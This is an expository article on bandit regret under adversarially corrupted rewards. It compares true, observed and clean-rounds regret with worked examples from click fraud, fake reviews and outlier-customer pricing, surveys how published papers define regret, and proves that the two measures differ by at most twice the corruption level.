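# Regret under corrupted rewards: measuring a learner against true or observed rewards

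## Bandits, regret and corrupted rewards

Regret is the usual measure of how well an algorithm performs when it must choose repeatedly while still learning which choices are good. It is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the total reward the algorithm collected, so lower is better. This definition assumes a single set of rewards, but in some settings someone tampers with the rewards before the algorithm receives them, so the true rewards differ from the observed ones. Fake clicks on advertisements and fake restaurant reviews are common examples. The same run can have different regret on the true and observed rewards, and published results use both measures.

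### The bandit problem

Most of the theory starts from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit" in American slang. A gambler faces a row of slot machines and must decide which one to play with each coin. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient based on what happened to earlier patients. Choosing which advertisement to show the next visitor to a website is a similar problem.

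There are K arms, which are the available choices, and T rounds. Each round runs as follows.

1. The environment sets a reward for every arm, a number between 0 and 1.
2. The learner (the usual word for the algorithm) plays one arm, often by drawing it at random from probabilities that it has worked out from earlier rounds.
3. The learner collects the reward of that arm and sees its value. The rewards of the other K − 1 arms stay hidden.

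The hidden rewards make the problem hard. A doctor gets no data on a treatment she never tries, so the learner has to use some rounds to try arms that look worse, in case they are not. It may settle permanently on a bad arm if it does this too rarely, and it loses too much reward if it does this too often.

In the expert problem, which is closely related to the bandit problem, the learner sees the outcome of every choice after each round. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an investor who can look up the next day how every stock did, including the ones she didn't buy, so she has no need to explore. For two standard algorithms built on the same idea, Seldin proves that regret is at most √(2T ln K) when the learner sees all outcomes, and at most √(2KT ln K), a factor of √K larger, when it sees only one.

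Papers on experts usually use losses, while papers on stochastic bandits use rewards. A reward between 0 and 1 can be converted to a loss in the same range with the formula loss = 1 − reward. Regret is the difference between two totals, so the constant cancels, and a statement about regret still holds after the conversion if the order of subtraction is reversed.

### Regret, pseudo-regret and the gap

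Write rₜ(a) for the reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ for the arm the learner played. The regret after T rounds is

R = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

The comparator is the arm that attains the maximum, a single arm chosen in hindsight and played for all T rounds. A learner with zero regret has earned as much as the best single arm, which may still be far less than someone switching arms with perfect foresight would have earned.

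When regret compares a learner with the arm that did best in hindsight, it includes that arm's luck. In Seldin's illustration, each of K arms pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, every strategy earns 5,000 on average, but the luckiest arm averages about 5,077. The learner therefore has an expected regret of about 77, even though it had no chance to make a mistake. For large K and T, this excess approaches √(½T ln K).

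Pseudo-regret removes the effect by averaging before it picks the best arm:

R̄ = maxₐ E[ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ],

where E is the average over all the randomness, in the rewards and in the learner's own draws. The comparator is now the arm that is best in expectation, and in the coin example the pseudo-regret is zero. It can never exceed the expected regret. Most work on stochastic bandits uses it, because comparing a learner with the arm that is really best seems more sensible than comparing it with the arm that happened to get lucky. The averaging has a price, though: runs with very large regret can disappear behind runs in which the learner beat the comparator.

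When each arm has a fixed mean reward μ(a), pseudo-regret takes a simple form. Let μ* be the highest of the means. The gap of an arm is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the average cost of playing that arm once in place of the best one. If N(a) counts the plays of arm a, then

R̄ = Σₐ Δ(a) · E[N(a)].

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the gap is 0.3, and a learner that plays the worse arm 40 times has a pseudo-regret of 40 × 0.3 = 12. The timing of those plays and the rewards they returned don't affect this number. Δ with no arm specified is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

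### Stochastic and adversarial rewards

How low regret can go depends on how the rewards are generated. In the stochastic setting, each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner, so past rewards are a reliable guide to future ones. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of log T/Δ² plays, and each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the pseudo-regret, which is therefore of order log T/Δ. Seldin works this out for UCB1, an algorithm that always plays the arm with the highest sum of estimated mean and uncertainty margin. Up to a small constant, UCB1 plays a worse arm at most 6 ln T/Δ² times. With a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, the bound is about 920 plays, which add about 276 to the pseudo-regret. Doubling the number of rounds adds only about 14 more.

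The adversarial setting does not assume that rewards are drawn from distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round to any value, possibly out of malice. If the owner can predict the learner's next move, he can set that machine's payout to zero, so the learner has to randomise. By doing so, it can keep its regret against the best single machine to order √T over T rounds, whatever the owner does. For K = 2 machines and a million rounds, the bandit bound of √(2KT ln K) is about 1,665, and doubling the rounds adds nearly 700.

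No algorithm can improve on √T growth in this setting. The adversary can make all K machines alike except one, which is better by roughly √(K/T), a gap too small for the learner to find the better machine reliably in T rounds. This instance is itself stochastic, but the logarithmic rate for stochastic bandits doesn't apply because it assumes a gap that stays fixed as T grows, whereas the adversary can choose a smaller gap for a larger T.

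An adversary may also adapt, setting rewards in response to the learner's earlier plays. Regret is then harder to interpret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out. The formula computes the comparator's total from the rewards its arm had during the actual run, but the adversary might have set different rewards if the learner had played that arm throughout.

### The corruption protocol

Plenty of real data is neither purely stochastic nor purely adversarial. Most traffic to an online advertisement comes from genuine users, whose clicks roughly follow a fixed distribution, but a little comes from bots. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a bot that repeatedly runs searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it. This makes the ad's click rate look poor, so a competitor's ad gets the slot. Treating all of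 this traffic as adversarial would protect the learner but lose the logarithmic regret rate. Treating it as stochastic is worse, because stochastic algorithms base most of their decisions on a few early observations. An adversary who corrupts on the order of log T rounds at the start can make the learner permanently discard the best arm, after which regret grows linearly with T.

Their model sits between the two. The true rewards are stochastic, and an adversary with limited reach alters some of them before the learner looks. In each round:

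1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a true reward for every arm from that arm's fixed distribution.
3. The adversary sees these true rewards, along with everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces them with altered rewards, again between 0 and 1. It may leave some or all of them as they are.
4. The learner draws its arm from the probabilities of step 1 and sees the altered reward of that arm.

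The adversary knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm, but not which arm it will choose. The learner sees only rewards that the adversary may have corrupted, and is not told which rounds were corrupted.

The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward in that round. For example, suppose a website recommends one of two restaurants in each round and receives a rating between 0 and 1. Restaurant A has a true mean rating of 0.8 and restaurant B has 0.5, but somebody is faking ratings.

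| Round | True rewards (A, B) | Altered rewards (A, B) | Largest change | Arm played | Learner sees | Change on the arm played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.8 | A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | B | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | A | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6 | B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Here C = 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.8. The adversary changed both ratings in round 4, but only the larger change counts toward C. The altered ratings put B ahead over the four rounds, 2.3 to 1.4, although A is the better restaurant.

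Because no change can exceed 1, C is at most the number of tampered rounds, which is three in this example. The two are equal only when every tampered round contains a change of the full size. The learner normally doesn't know C. Lykouris and colleagues designed their main algorithm to run without it, and the guarantee then depends on how much corruption actually occurs.

The last column of the table adds up to 1.1, which is less than C. This sum is the pulled-arm corruption, which counts only the changes to arms that the learner played. The natural sum to use depends on what the adversary knows when it acts. A weak adversary fixes its change to every arm before the learner draws an arm, while a strong adversary chooses its change after seeing which arm the learner drew. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the same distinction as the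 one between the two sums. C measures the weak adversary's corruption because it includes the changes to every arm. A strong adversary can be pictured as planning a change for every arm in advance but making only the change to the arm drawn, so its total is the pulled-arm corruption.

With the same budget, a strong adversary does more damage than a weak one because it can save its corruption for rounds when the learner plays a rarely played arm, where one false reading has a large effect on the learner's estimates. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) makes this point and classes the adversary in the protocol above as weak. The difference matters only if the learner randomises. If the history fully determines the next arm, a weak adversary can predict it and corrupt only that arm's reward.

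In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary shifts an arm's expected reward rather than the individual draw. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) study a corrupted version of the expert problem in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, where the learner sees the altered losses of all the experts but incurs the true loss.

The four steps specify what the learner sees but not what it earns, and the two papers that founded the subject define earnings differently. Lykouris and colleagues (2018) treat the altered reward as both the feedback and the payoff, and they compute regret on altered rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, keep essentially the same protocol but score the learner on the original means of the arms it played. In the restaurant example,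 the learner earns 2.1 by the 2018 rule and 2.6 by the 2019 rule. Each paper also mentions the other's choice as a variant.

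## Choosing which rewards count and which comparator to use

Defining regret under corruption requires two choices. The learner's score can come from the true rewards or the observed ones. The comparator can be the arm with the highest true mean or the arm with the highest total reward after corruption. These choices hardly matter without an adversary, because the resulting regrets differ only through randomness in the rewards, but an adversary can make the learner that ranks best under one definition rank last under another.

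### The formulas

As before, rₜ(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ is the arm the learner played. The observed reward is r̃ₜ(a), a* is the arm with the highest true mean μ*, and S is the set of rounds in which the adversary changed something. Four measures recur in the literature.

True regret uses the true means throughout:

R_true = Σₜ [ μ* − μ(aₜ) ].

The adversary's changes don't appear in this formula. They affect true regret only by misleading the learner into playing worse arms.

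Observed regret uses the altered rewards throughout, including for the choice of comparator:

R_obs = maxₐ Σₜ r̃ₜ(a) − Σₜ r̃ₜ(aₜ).

Clean-rounds regret has the same form, but the sums skip every round in S:

R_clean = maxₐ Σ_{t∉S} r̃ₜ(a) − Σ_{t∉S} r̃ₜ(aₜ).

Observed and true rewards are equal in the rounds that remain, so it makes no difference which of them the formula uses.

The last measure takes the comparator from the true rewards and the scores from the observed ones. It is the observed regret against the clean-best arm:

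R_obs(a*) = Σₜ r̃ₜ(a*) − Σₜ r̃ₜ(aₜ).

Regret measured on observed rewards against the truly best arm comes up naturally in proofs. An algorithm updates on observed rewards, so a standard analysis bounds its regret on those, but the analyst cares about the arm that is really best. Amir and colleagues bound this form of regret first and then convert to true losses, which adds at most 2C. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, states a main theorem in this form. The comparator there is one fixed action, which under corrupted stochastic losses is the action with the lowest true mean, and the losses of both the learner and the comparator are measured after corruption.

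The fifth possible combination, true rewards against the arm that looked best, has no obvious use. It would measure how much the learner lost by not following the arm the adversary promoted.

### One example, four scores

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.7 and arm B always gives 0.5, for 1,000 rounds. In the first 500 rounds, the adversary shows A's reward as 0.2 and leaves B's unchanged. This changes A's reward by 0.5 in each of those rounds, so the total corruption is C = 250.

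| Learner | True regret | Observed regret | Clean-rounds regret | Observed regret against the clean-best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always plays B | 200 | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| Plays B for 600 rounds, then A | 120 | −80 | 20 | −130 |

In the true-regret column, each play of B adds 0.2 to the regret. For observed regret, A's total is 500 × 0.2 + 500 × 0.7 = 450 and B's is 500, so B is the comparator and a learner that always plays A has an observed regret of 50. Clean-rounds regret covers only rounds 501 to 1,000, in which A is the better arm and each play of B again adds 0.2. In the last column, the comparator is A, with its observed total of 450.

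The learner that always plays A makes the right choice all thousand times but has the worst observed regret of the three. Always playing B has zero observed regret, even though it is the worst policy on true rewards. Someone who picked an algorithm by observed regret would therefore prefer always-B to always-A.

The two learners that played B during the attack saw no false rewards, so their pulled-arm corruption is zero and their totals are 500 and 580 under both true and observed rewards. The corruption changed their regret only by lowering the comparator from A's true total of 700 to B's total of 500. A learner can therefore have an accurate record of its own rewards and still get a misleading regret figure, because the false rewards were recorded for an arm it wasn't playing.

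The two observed-reward columns differ by exactly 50 in every row, which is B's observed total minus A's. Whenever the adversary's changes don't depend on what the learner plays, switching the comparator shifts every learner's score by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking. The ranking depends on which rewards count. The comparator sets the zero point, which affects what a guarantee means. For example, zero regret against B means an average of 0.5 per round, although 0.7 was available. If the adversary reacts to the learner's plays, different learners face different observed rewards, and the shift is no longer the same for all of them.

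### Why regret can be negative

True regret can't be negative, because no arm has a higher true mean than the best one. Observed regret can be, because the learner can switch arms while the comparator must play a single arm for all 1,000 rounds.

The third learner in the table benefits from this. It played B while A looked bad, then played A for 400 of the 500 rounds after A's observed reward recovered. It earned 580, which is 80 more than B's total. A learner that switched at round 500 would have earned 600, for an observed regret of −100. Its true regret would still be 100, because it spent 500 rounds on the worse arm.

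The −130 in the last column is the sum of two parts. In the 500 altered rounds, the learner received 0.5 per round from B while A's observed reward was 0.2, which contributes −150. In the clean rounds, it played B 100 times when A was better, which contributes +20. The −150 arises only because the adversary lowered the comparator's observed rewards, and it hides the learner's real loss of 20.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same cancellation in a harsher example. One arm's true reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0, but in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the arms look identical to the learner. Suppose the learner plays each arm half the time for 1,000 rounds. Its true regret is about 500, but its observed regret against the good arm is near zero. In the roughly 500 rounds without a swap, the good arm's observed reward is 1 and the learner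 averages 0.5, so the learner falls behind by about 250. In the swapped rounds, the good arm's observed reward is 0 and the learner still averages 0.5, so it gains back about 250.

No algorithm could have told these arms apart. But an observed regret near zero wrongly suggests that there was little reward to lose, when the learner lost half of what was available. An algorithm can therefore have a strong guarantee on observed regret and still do badly on the true rewards.

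### Does the corruption change the payoff, or only the report of it?

Which rewards matter depends on what the corruption does outside the algorithm, so the formulas are not enough to decide the question. The literature contains two arguments about it.

Gupta and colleagues write that for click fraud and fake reviews, the cases that motivated the subject, regret on the corrupted rewards is "arguably not the 'correct' notion", because fraudulent rewards are outliers of no interest in themselves and the goal is to do well on the rest. They propose clean-rounds regret to fit this goal, although their main theorem concerns true regret. Their argument depends on what the designer wants, not on who received the money. An advertising platform might keep the fee for a fraudulent click and still not want fraudsters to influence which ads it chooses.

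Ito holds that either notion can be right, depending on the application, and gives the example of prediction with expert advice. If someone corrupts the experts' predictions, the losses after corruption should count, because a learner that follows a corrupted expert makes a bad prediction and incurs the resulting loss. The true losses should count if someone corrupts only what the learner observes.

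These positions are compatible, since one is about fraud and the other about the model in general. Ito's is more useful as a working rule. It bases the choice on whether the corruption changes the payoff or only the report of it. Gupta and colleagues' argument covers the cases this rule misses, where the payoff really did change but nobody wants to optimise for it.

In the experts setting, suppose an electricity company chooses each day between several demand forecasts. If an intruder tampers with the temperature data behind one forecast, that forecast becomes wrong, and a company that follows it buys the wrong amount of power and loses money. The observed losses are then real losses. If the intruder instead falsifies the archive of past forecast errors, the forecasts are as good as before, and the company should judge its choices on true losses.

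**A faulty sensor.** A greenhouse controller scores heating programmes with a thermometer that reads too low whenever programme A is running. The plants respond to the actual temperature, so only the report is wrong and true regret is the right measure. With the numbers from the table, a controller that always ran A has no true regret, even if A looks worse in its log. The answer changes if the reading itself determines a payment, as when a supplier bills from a meter, because a false reading then costs somebody money.

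Fake reviews come in two forms, one suited to true regret and the other to clean-rounds regret. In the first, a real diner visits the recommended restaurant in every round and somebody falsifies the rating afterwards. Always recommending B then gives 1,000 people a meal that is worse by 0.2, so the true regret of 200 is the right total. In the second, the first 500 "diners" are fake accounts that never ate anywhere. Only 500 people had the worse meal, so the clean-rounds regret of 100 is the right total. True regret would also count 500 recommendations that nobody received. The corruption protocol obscures this difference because it assumes a true reward behind every altered one.

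In Lykouris and colleagues' click-fraud example, the bot never clicks, so the platform earns nothing from its page views, and one could argue that the observed zeros are the payoff. But there was no genuine user to show a better ad to. Amir and colleagues say that such systems aim to perform well on the true population of non-malicious users. Taken literally, that favours excluding the bot's page views, though their definition sums true regret over all rounds.

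Clean-rounds regret can use the worse arm as the comparator, because an adversary that sees the true rewards before it acts can influence which rounds stay clean. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.7, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and each otherwise pays 0. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, A pays 1 and B pays 0 in about 350 of them. If the adversary corrupts 250 of these, the remaining rounds contain a total reward of about 450 for A and 500 for B. B becomes the comparator, so a learner that always plays B has zero clean-rounds regret, although B is the worse arm.

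The adversary could also make each alteration as small as 0.001 and still remove the round from the sum, so all of this could be done with a total corruption of 0.25. Gupta and colleagues therefore measure corruption by the number of altered rounds when they use clean-rounds regret. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping a* as the comparator and summing μ* − μ(aₜ) over the clean rounds only, which would give the always-B learner a regret of 150. If bots turn up regardless of how genuine users would have behaved, the remaining rounds are representative and the original formula works well enough.

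Lykouris and colleagues also list corruptions that involve no fraud, such as construction work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. Diners have a worse evening, so the true payoff has changed. If the table describes a case like this, A is truly worth only 0.2 for 500 rounds, B is the better single choice over the whole period, and always recommending A has a true regret of 50. The learner that switched has a regret of −80 because it did better than either restaurant alone, and that gain is real.

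Their other examples also include both real changes in reward and errors in the record. A spike in internet searches after an unexpected event is real demand, while an error in data collection affects only the record. Under their formal rule, the learner receives the altered reward as its payoff. This suits the construction work and the search spike but suits fraud much less well, even though fraud is the first application they describe.

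### Unusual customers who pay real money

Retail is harder to classify. A shop may regard some customers as outliers because their behaviour doesn't fit its model of demand, but their purchases add to its revenue like anyone else's. Papers on this problem define regret in several ways.

Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, study a retailer who can display at most K of N products at a time. Each customer buys one of the displayed products or nothing. A typical customer picks product i with probability vᵢ/(1 + Σvⱼ), where vᵢ is the product's unknown appeal and the sum runs over the products on display. At most a fraction ε of the T customers are outliers, who may choose in any way. The retailer collects revenue from both groups, but regret in the 2019 version ignores what outliers pay. It compares the revenue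 of the chosen display with that of the best display for typical customers, calculating both as if every customer were typical.

The journal version, Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2023), published under the same title, names two measures of regret. "Typically optimal, typically evaluated" regret is the 2019 definition and corresponds to true regret. "Best-in-hindsight" regret scores every display on the customer who actually came and compares the retailer with the single display that would have earned the most from the whole mix of customers. This is observed regret in its pseudo-regret form.

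Suppose an outlier customer would buy only an umbrella, and the best display for typical customers has no umbrellas. A retailer using that display loses the sale but incurs no typical-customer regret in that round. The lost sale can count toward best-in-hindsight regret, but only if a display with umbrellas would have earned more over the whole season.

Chen and colleagues prove their upper bounds for the typical-customer measure, because best-in-hindsight regret can exceed it by at most the number of outliers. That choice makes sense for a theorem, but a retailer still has to choose the measure that fits its business. One of the paper's examples of outlier behaviour is a run of unusual purchases in a holiday season. Those shoppers pay in full, so best-in-hindsight regret seems to describe the season's results better. The typical-customer measure suits a retailer that is using the season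 to learn what to display for the rest of the year.

*Robust Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning in the Presence of Outlier Customers* (Chen and Wang, 2022) defines regret in a third way, using different sets of rewards for the comparator and the learner. The comparator's total is the best revenue obtainable if every customer were typical, while the learner's total is the revenue it actually collected, including revenue from outliers.

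For example, suppose typical demand at price p is 1 − p, so the best price is 0.5 and the expected revenue is 0.25 per period. Stock is unlimited, and 50 of the 1,000 periods have outliers. A retailer posts a price of 0.5 in every period.

- If the outliers buy nothing, the retailer collects 237.5 against a benchmark of 250, and its regret is 12.5.
- If the outliers buy at any price, it collects 262.5, and its regret is −12.5.

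The pricing policy is the same in both cases and is the best one for typical customers. The regret differs only because different customers came. If the comparator is instead the total that a price of 0.5 would earn from the customers who came, regret is zero in both cases. Observed regret against the best price in hindsight is zero in the first case and about 0.7 in the second, where a slightly higher price would have earned more from the eager outliers.

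The mixed definition gives strange results in the earlier two-arm example too. The benchmark is 700, so a learner that always plays A has a regret of 250, one that always plays B has 200, and one that switches after 600 rounds has 120. Even a learner with perfect foresight would have a regret of 100, because no learner could collect more than 600.

Chen and Wang point out that a different benchmark for the outlier periods would change their upper bound by at most the order of εT, the number of those periods, and that the bound already contains a term of this size. They also considered the best price in hindsight, but they say it is unclear whether regret of order √T is attainable against that benchmark. This doubt concerns markets with many outliers, because the two benchmarks differ by at most εT and the existing bound therefore already gives order √T when outliers are few. These arguments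 are a reasonable defence of a growth rate, but they don't help a manager who wants to know whether the pricing policy caused a loss of 12.5.

Two recent papers on pricing again use true rewards to measure regret. Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, study a seller who faces buyers with the same unknown valuation v*. A buyer purchases if the price is at most v*, and in up to C rounds an adversary may falsify the report of whether a sale took place. The comparator earns v* in every round. The notation can mislead because they define revenue as the price times a sale indicator σₜ and then use the same symbol for the falsified report. In their regret analysis, however, the seller earns the price whenever it is at most v*, regardless of the report.

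Suppose the buyer's true value is v* = 0.6, and regret is measured against true rewards. A price of 0.5 produces a sale and a regret of 0.1, even if the adversary reports no sale. A price of 0.7 produces no sale and a regret of 0.6, even if the adversary reports a sale. This is the right way to measure regret when the adversary corrupts only the record of sales.

The case for counting true rewards is less convincing for some of the behaviour these models are meant to cover. In *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) give buyers who act irrationally or strategically as examples of corruption, but they too compute revenue from true valuations. They let the valuation vary with observable features of each sale, so their comparator is a rule that posts the exact valuation every time rather than a single fixed price.

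A strategic buyer may refuse a price of 0.5 for an item she values at 0.6, hoping that the seller will charge less next time. The formula gives a regret of 0.1, but the seller earns nothing and is 0.6 worse off than if it had sold at her valuation. If an irrational buyer pays 0.7 for the same item, the formula errs in the other direction. It gives a regret of 0.6, even though the seller earned more than the comparator.

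If valuations are at most 1, counting the money actually received would change the seller's total by at most C. The guarantees in both papers grow at least in proportion to C, so their rates would stay the same. A particular seller's regret may still change, so a business with many strategic buyers should compute it from its actual receipts.

### A click that the platform bills and later refunds

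Some corruption changes the payoff only temporarily or only in part. For example, a platform might charge one euro per click and have 10,000 page views to fill. If it shows ad A every time, 500 genuine users click. If it shows ad B every time, 300 genuine users click and a botnet adds 400 fake clicks. The platform bills B's advertiser for all 700 clicks, then some weeks later detects 350 of the fake ones and refunds them.

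| Rewards used | Always A earns | Always B earns | Regret of always A | Regret of always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount billed at the time of the click | 500 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| Amount kept after refunds | 500 | 350 | 0 | 150 |
| Genuine clicks only | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |

The algorithm learns from the first row because only that row is available when it chooses the next ad. The platform's accounts are based on the second row. Neither the observed rewards nor the true rewards match the money the platform keeps, so a platform that cares about revenue must define regret using a third set of rewards, the settled payments.

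Whether a fake click changes the payoff or only the report of it depends on whether the platform catches it. If the platform refunds the click, the payoff is zero and the original bill was a false report. If the platform never detects the click, it keeps the euro, and the payoff itself has changed. How well the platform detects fraud can therefore determine which ad earns more. With fewer than 200 refunds, B would bring in more than A, and a learner that always showed B would have no regret on settled payments.

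The remaining 50 euros came from fake clicks that nobody detected. They count under the payoff test, since the platform has the money, but not under Gupta and colleagues' argument. An advertiser paid that money for visitors who didn't exist, and a platform that optimises for such income will show more of whatever the botnets are clicking on.

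## Reading a published bound and converting it to true rewards

A designer who wants to bound true regret will often find that the most attractive published bound is for observed regret. For the expert problem with N experts and corruption C, Amir and colleagues prove a true-regret bound of order log N/Δ + C. Ito proves an observed-regret bound of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ), which grows much more slowly with C. Ito lists the two bounds side by side and notes in a footnote that they use different definitions of regret.

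Both bounds also cover nearly the same algorithm, which gives each expert a weight that falls exponentially with its observed losses and uses a step size that shrinks over time. Most of the apparent improvement comes from measuring regret differently, and Ito says the older bound is already tight for true regret.

### Four things to look up

1. The regret formula, as displayed in the section that sets out the model.
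2. The rewards that stand in it, for the learner and for the comparator separately.
3. The definition of C.
4. Whether the bound holds on average or with high probability.

The formula matters because introductions are often imprecise. In their introduction, Gupta and colleagues describe regret as the best arm's total reward minus the player's, which fits either true or observed rewards, and C as the number of corrupted rounds. Their model section defines regret using true means and C as the sum of each round's largest change to a reward.

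Notation can also mislead, because ℓₜ stands for the true losses in Amir and colleagues' paper and for the corrupted losses in Ito's. Two formulas that look alike can therefore measure different things.

The phrase "regret without corruption" can also mislead. *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2022) extends Ito's type of result to a learner that picks a point from a convex set in each round and incurs a convex loss. The introduction gives Ito's bound as R + √(CR) and describes R as "the regret with respect to the uncorrupted data". In Ito's paper, R is the bound for an environment with no adversary, but the designer wants the regret on true rewards in a run where the adversary was present.

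The reader needs to check the comparator separately, because it can face different rewards from the learner, as in Chen and Wang's pricing paper. It can also be a harder standard than a single fixed choice. In *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (Jiang, 2023), a planner sets a budget in each period, then learns the period's demand and allocates resources within the budget. The comparator is a policy that knows every period's demand distribution in advance and may change its decisions from one period to the next.

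Definitions of C vary even more than definitions of regret. Gupta and colleagues use a total that varies from run to run because their adversary can react to the learner, and their high-probability bound applies to the total that occurred. Jiang counts altered rounds, however small the alteration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this count is at least as large as the total size of the alterations, so a bound stated in terms of the total still holds if the count replaces it, but a bound stated in terms of the count may not hold if the total replaces it.

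Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study a strong adversary and count only changes to the reward of the arm played. One of their bounds and Gupta and colleagues' main bound both contain a term KC, but C is a different quantity in each. Wang and colleagues' bound requires an algorithm that is given C in advance.

Some papers set no corruption budget. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each observation has a known probability ε, below one half, of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the arm's own. The false values can be arbitrarily large, so the total change has no upper limit.

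The table shows the results of the first three checks for ten papers. Where a paper doesn't explicitly explain its choice of rewards, the last column gives the feature of the model that suggests the reason.

| Year | Work | Rewards in the regret formula | Measure of corruption | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lykouris and colleagues | Observed | Largest change to any arm, summed over rounds | The altered reward is also the learner's payoff |
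| 2019 | Gupta and colleagues | True | Largest change to any arm, summed over rounds | Standard for stochastic bandits; fraudulent rewards are of no interest |
| 2020 | Amir and colleagues | True | Largest change to any expert, summed over rounds | Malicious users distort the feedback, but performance on genuine users is what matters |
| 2021 | Ito | Observed | Largest change to any expert's expected loss, summed over rounds | Suits cases where the experts' predictions are themselves corrupted |
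| 2022 | Sachs and colleagues | Observed | Largest gradient of the adversary's added loss, summed over rounds | Follows Ito and earlier bandit work |
| 2022 | Chen and Wang | True for the comparator, observed for the learner | Number of periods with outlier customers | A different benchmark would change the bound by at most the order of that number |
| 2023 | Agrawal and colleagues | True | Known probability of a false observation | Only the observations are corrupted |
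| 2023 | Jiang | Observed | Number of altered periods | Corruption may be a real shift in demand, though it may also be false information |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues | True | Change to the arm played, summed over rounds | The adversary alters only what the learner observes |
| 2026 | Kalupahana and colleagues | True | Number of falsified sale reports | The seller's revenue depends on the buyer's valuation, not on the report |

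If only the learner's observations are corrupted, a designer should convert Ito's bound to true losses before using it. This follows from his rule in the previous section.

### True and observed regret differ by at most 2C

Let dₜ(a) = r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a) be the adversary's change to arm a in round t, and let cₜ be the largest absolute change to any arm in that round, so that C = Σₜ cₜ. Now compare the learner with the truly best arm a*, first on observed rewards and then on true rewards:

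[Σₜ r̃ₜ(a*) − Σₜ r̃ₜ(aₜ)] − [Σₜ rₜ(a*) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)] = Σₜ [dₜ(a*) − dₜ(aₜ)].

Both dₜ(a*) and dₜ(aₜ) lie between −cₜ and cₜ, so their difference is at most 2cₜ in absolute value. The sum of these differences over all rounds is therefore at most 2C.

The second bracket uses the rewards actually drawn instead of the mean rewards used in true regret, but the two agree on average because the learner chooses its arm without seeing that round's true rewards. Expected true regret and expected observed regret against a* therefore differ by at most 2C, or twice the average of C if C varies between runs.

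Many bounds on observed regret use the arm that looked best as the comparator. Its observed total is at least that of a*, so an upper bound against it also holds against a*, and

E[R_true] ≤ E[R_obs] + 2C.

Amir and colleagues prove the inequality in this direction, which is the one a designer needs. Ito states it in both directions.

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.7 and arm B always gives 0.5, but the adversary shows both as 0.6. Each change is 0.1, so C is 100 after 1,000 rounds. A learner that always plays B has an observed regret of zero and a true regret of 200, which is 2C.

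If the adversary moves all rewards in the same direction, dₜ(a*) and dₜ(aₜ) have the same sign, so true and observed regret differ by at most C. In the previous section's example, where the adversary only lowered A's reward, the learner that always played B had a true regret of 200 and an observed regret of −50 against A, a difference of exactly C = 250.

The proof requires C to include the largest change to any arm, because the comparator's reward may change in rounds when the learner pulls a different arm. For example, the always-B learner's true and observed regrets differed by 250 even though the rewards of the arm it pulled were never changed.

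This matters when reading Wang and colleagues, whose adversary alters only the reward of the arm played. Their model doesn't define altered rewards for the other arms, so observed regret is undefined until those rewards are specified. If the other arms keep their true rewards, the changes cancel whenever the learner plays a*, and the two regrets differ by at most the pulled-arm corruption. If the altered rewards also include changes the adversary planned for arms the learner did not play, the difference can be far larger. A later section describes an attack that exploits this.

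Ito's C also needs care because it measures changes in expected losses. An adversary that adds or subtracts 0.2 on a coin flip would have C = 0. This is harmless if the coin flip is independent of the learner. But the adversary could raise an expert's loss in runs where the learner currently favours that expert and lower it in the others. The average change would still be zero, but the learner's average loss would go up. The 2C inequality therefore requires the expectation to be conditional on the history of the run so far.

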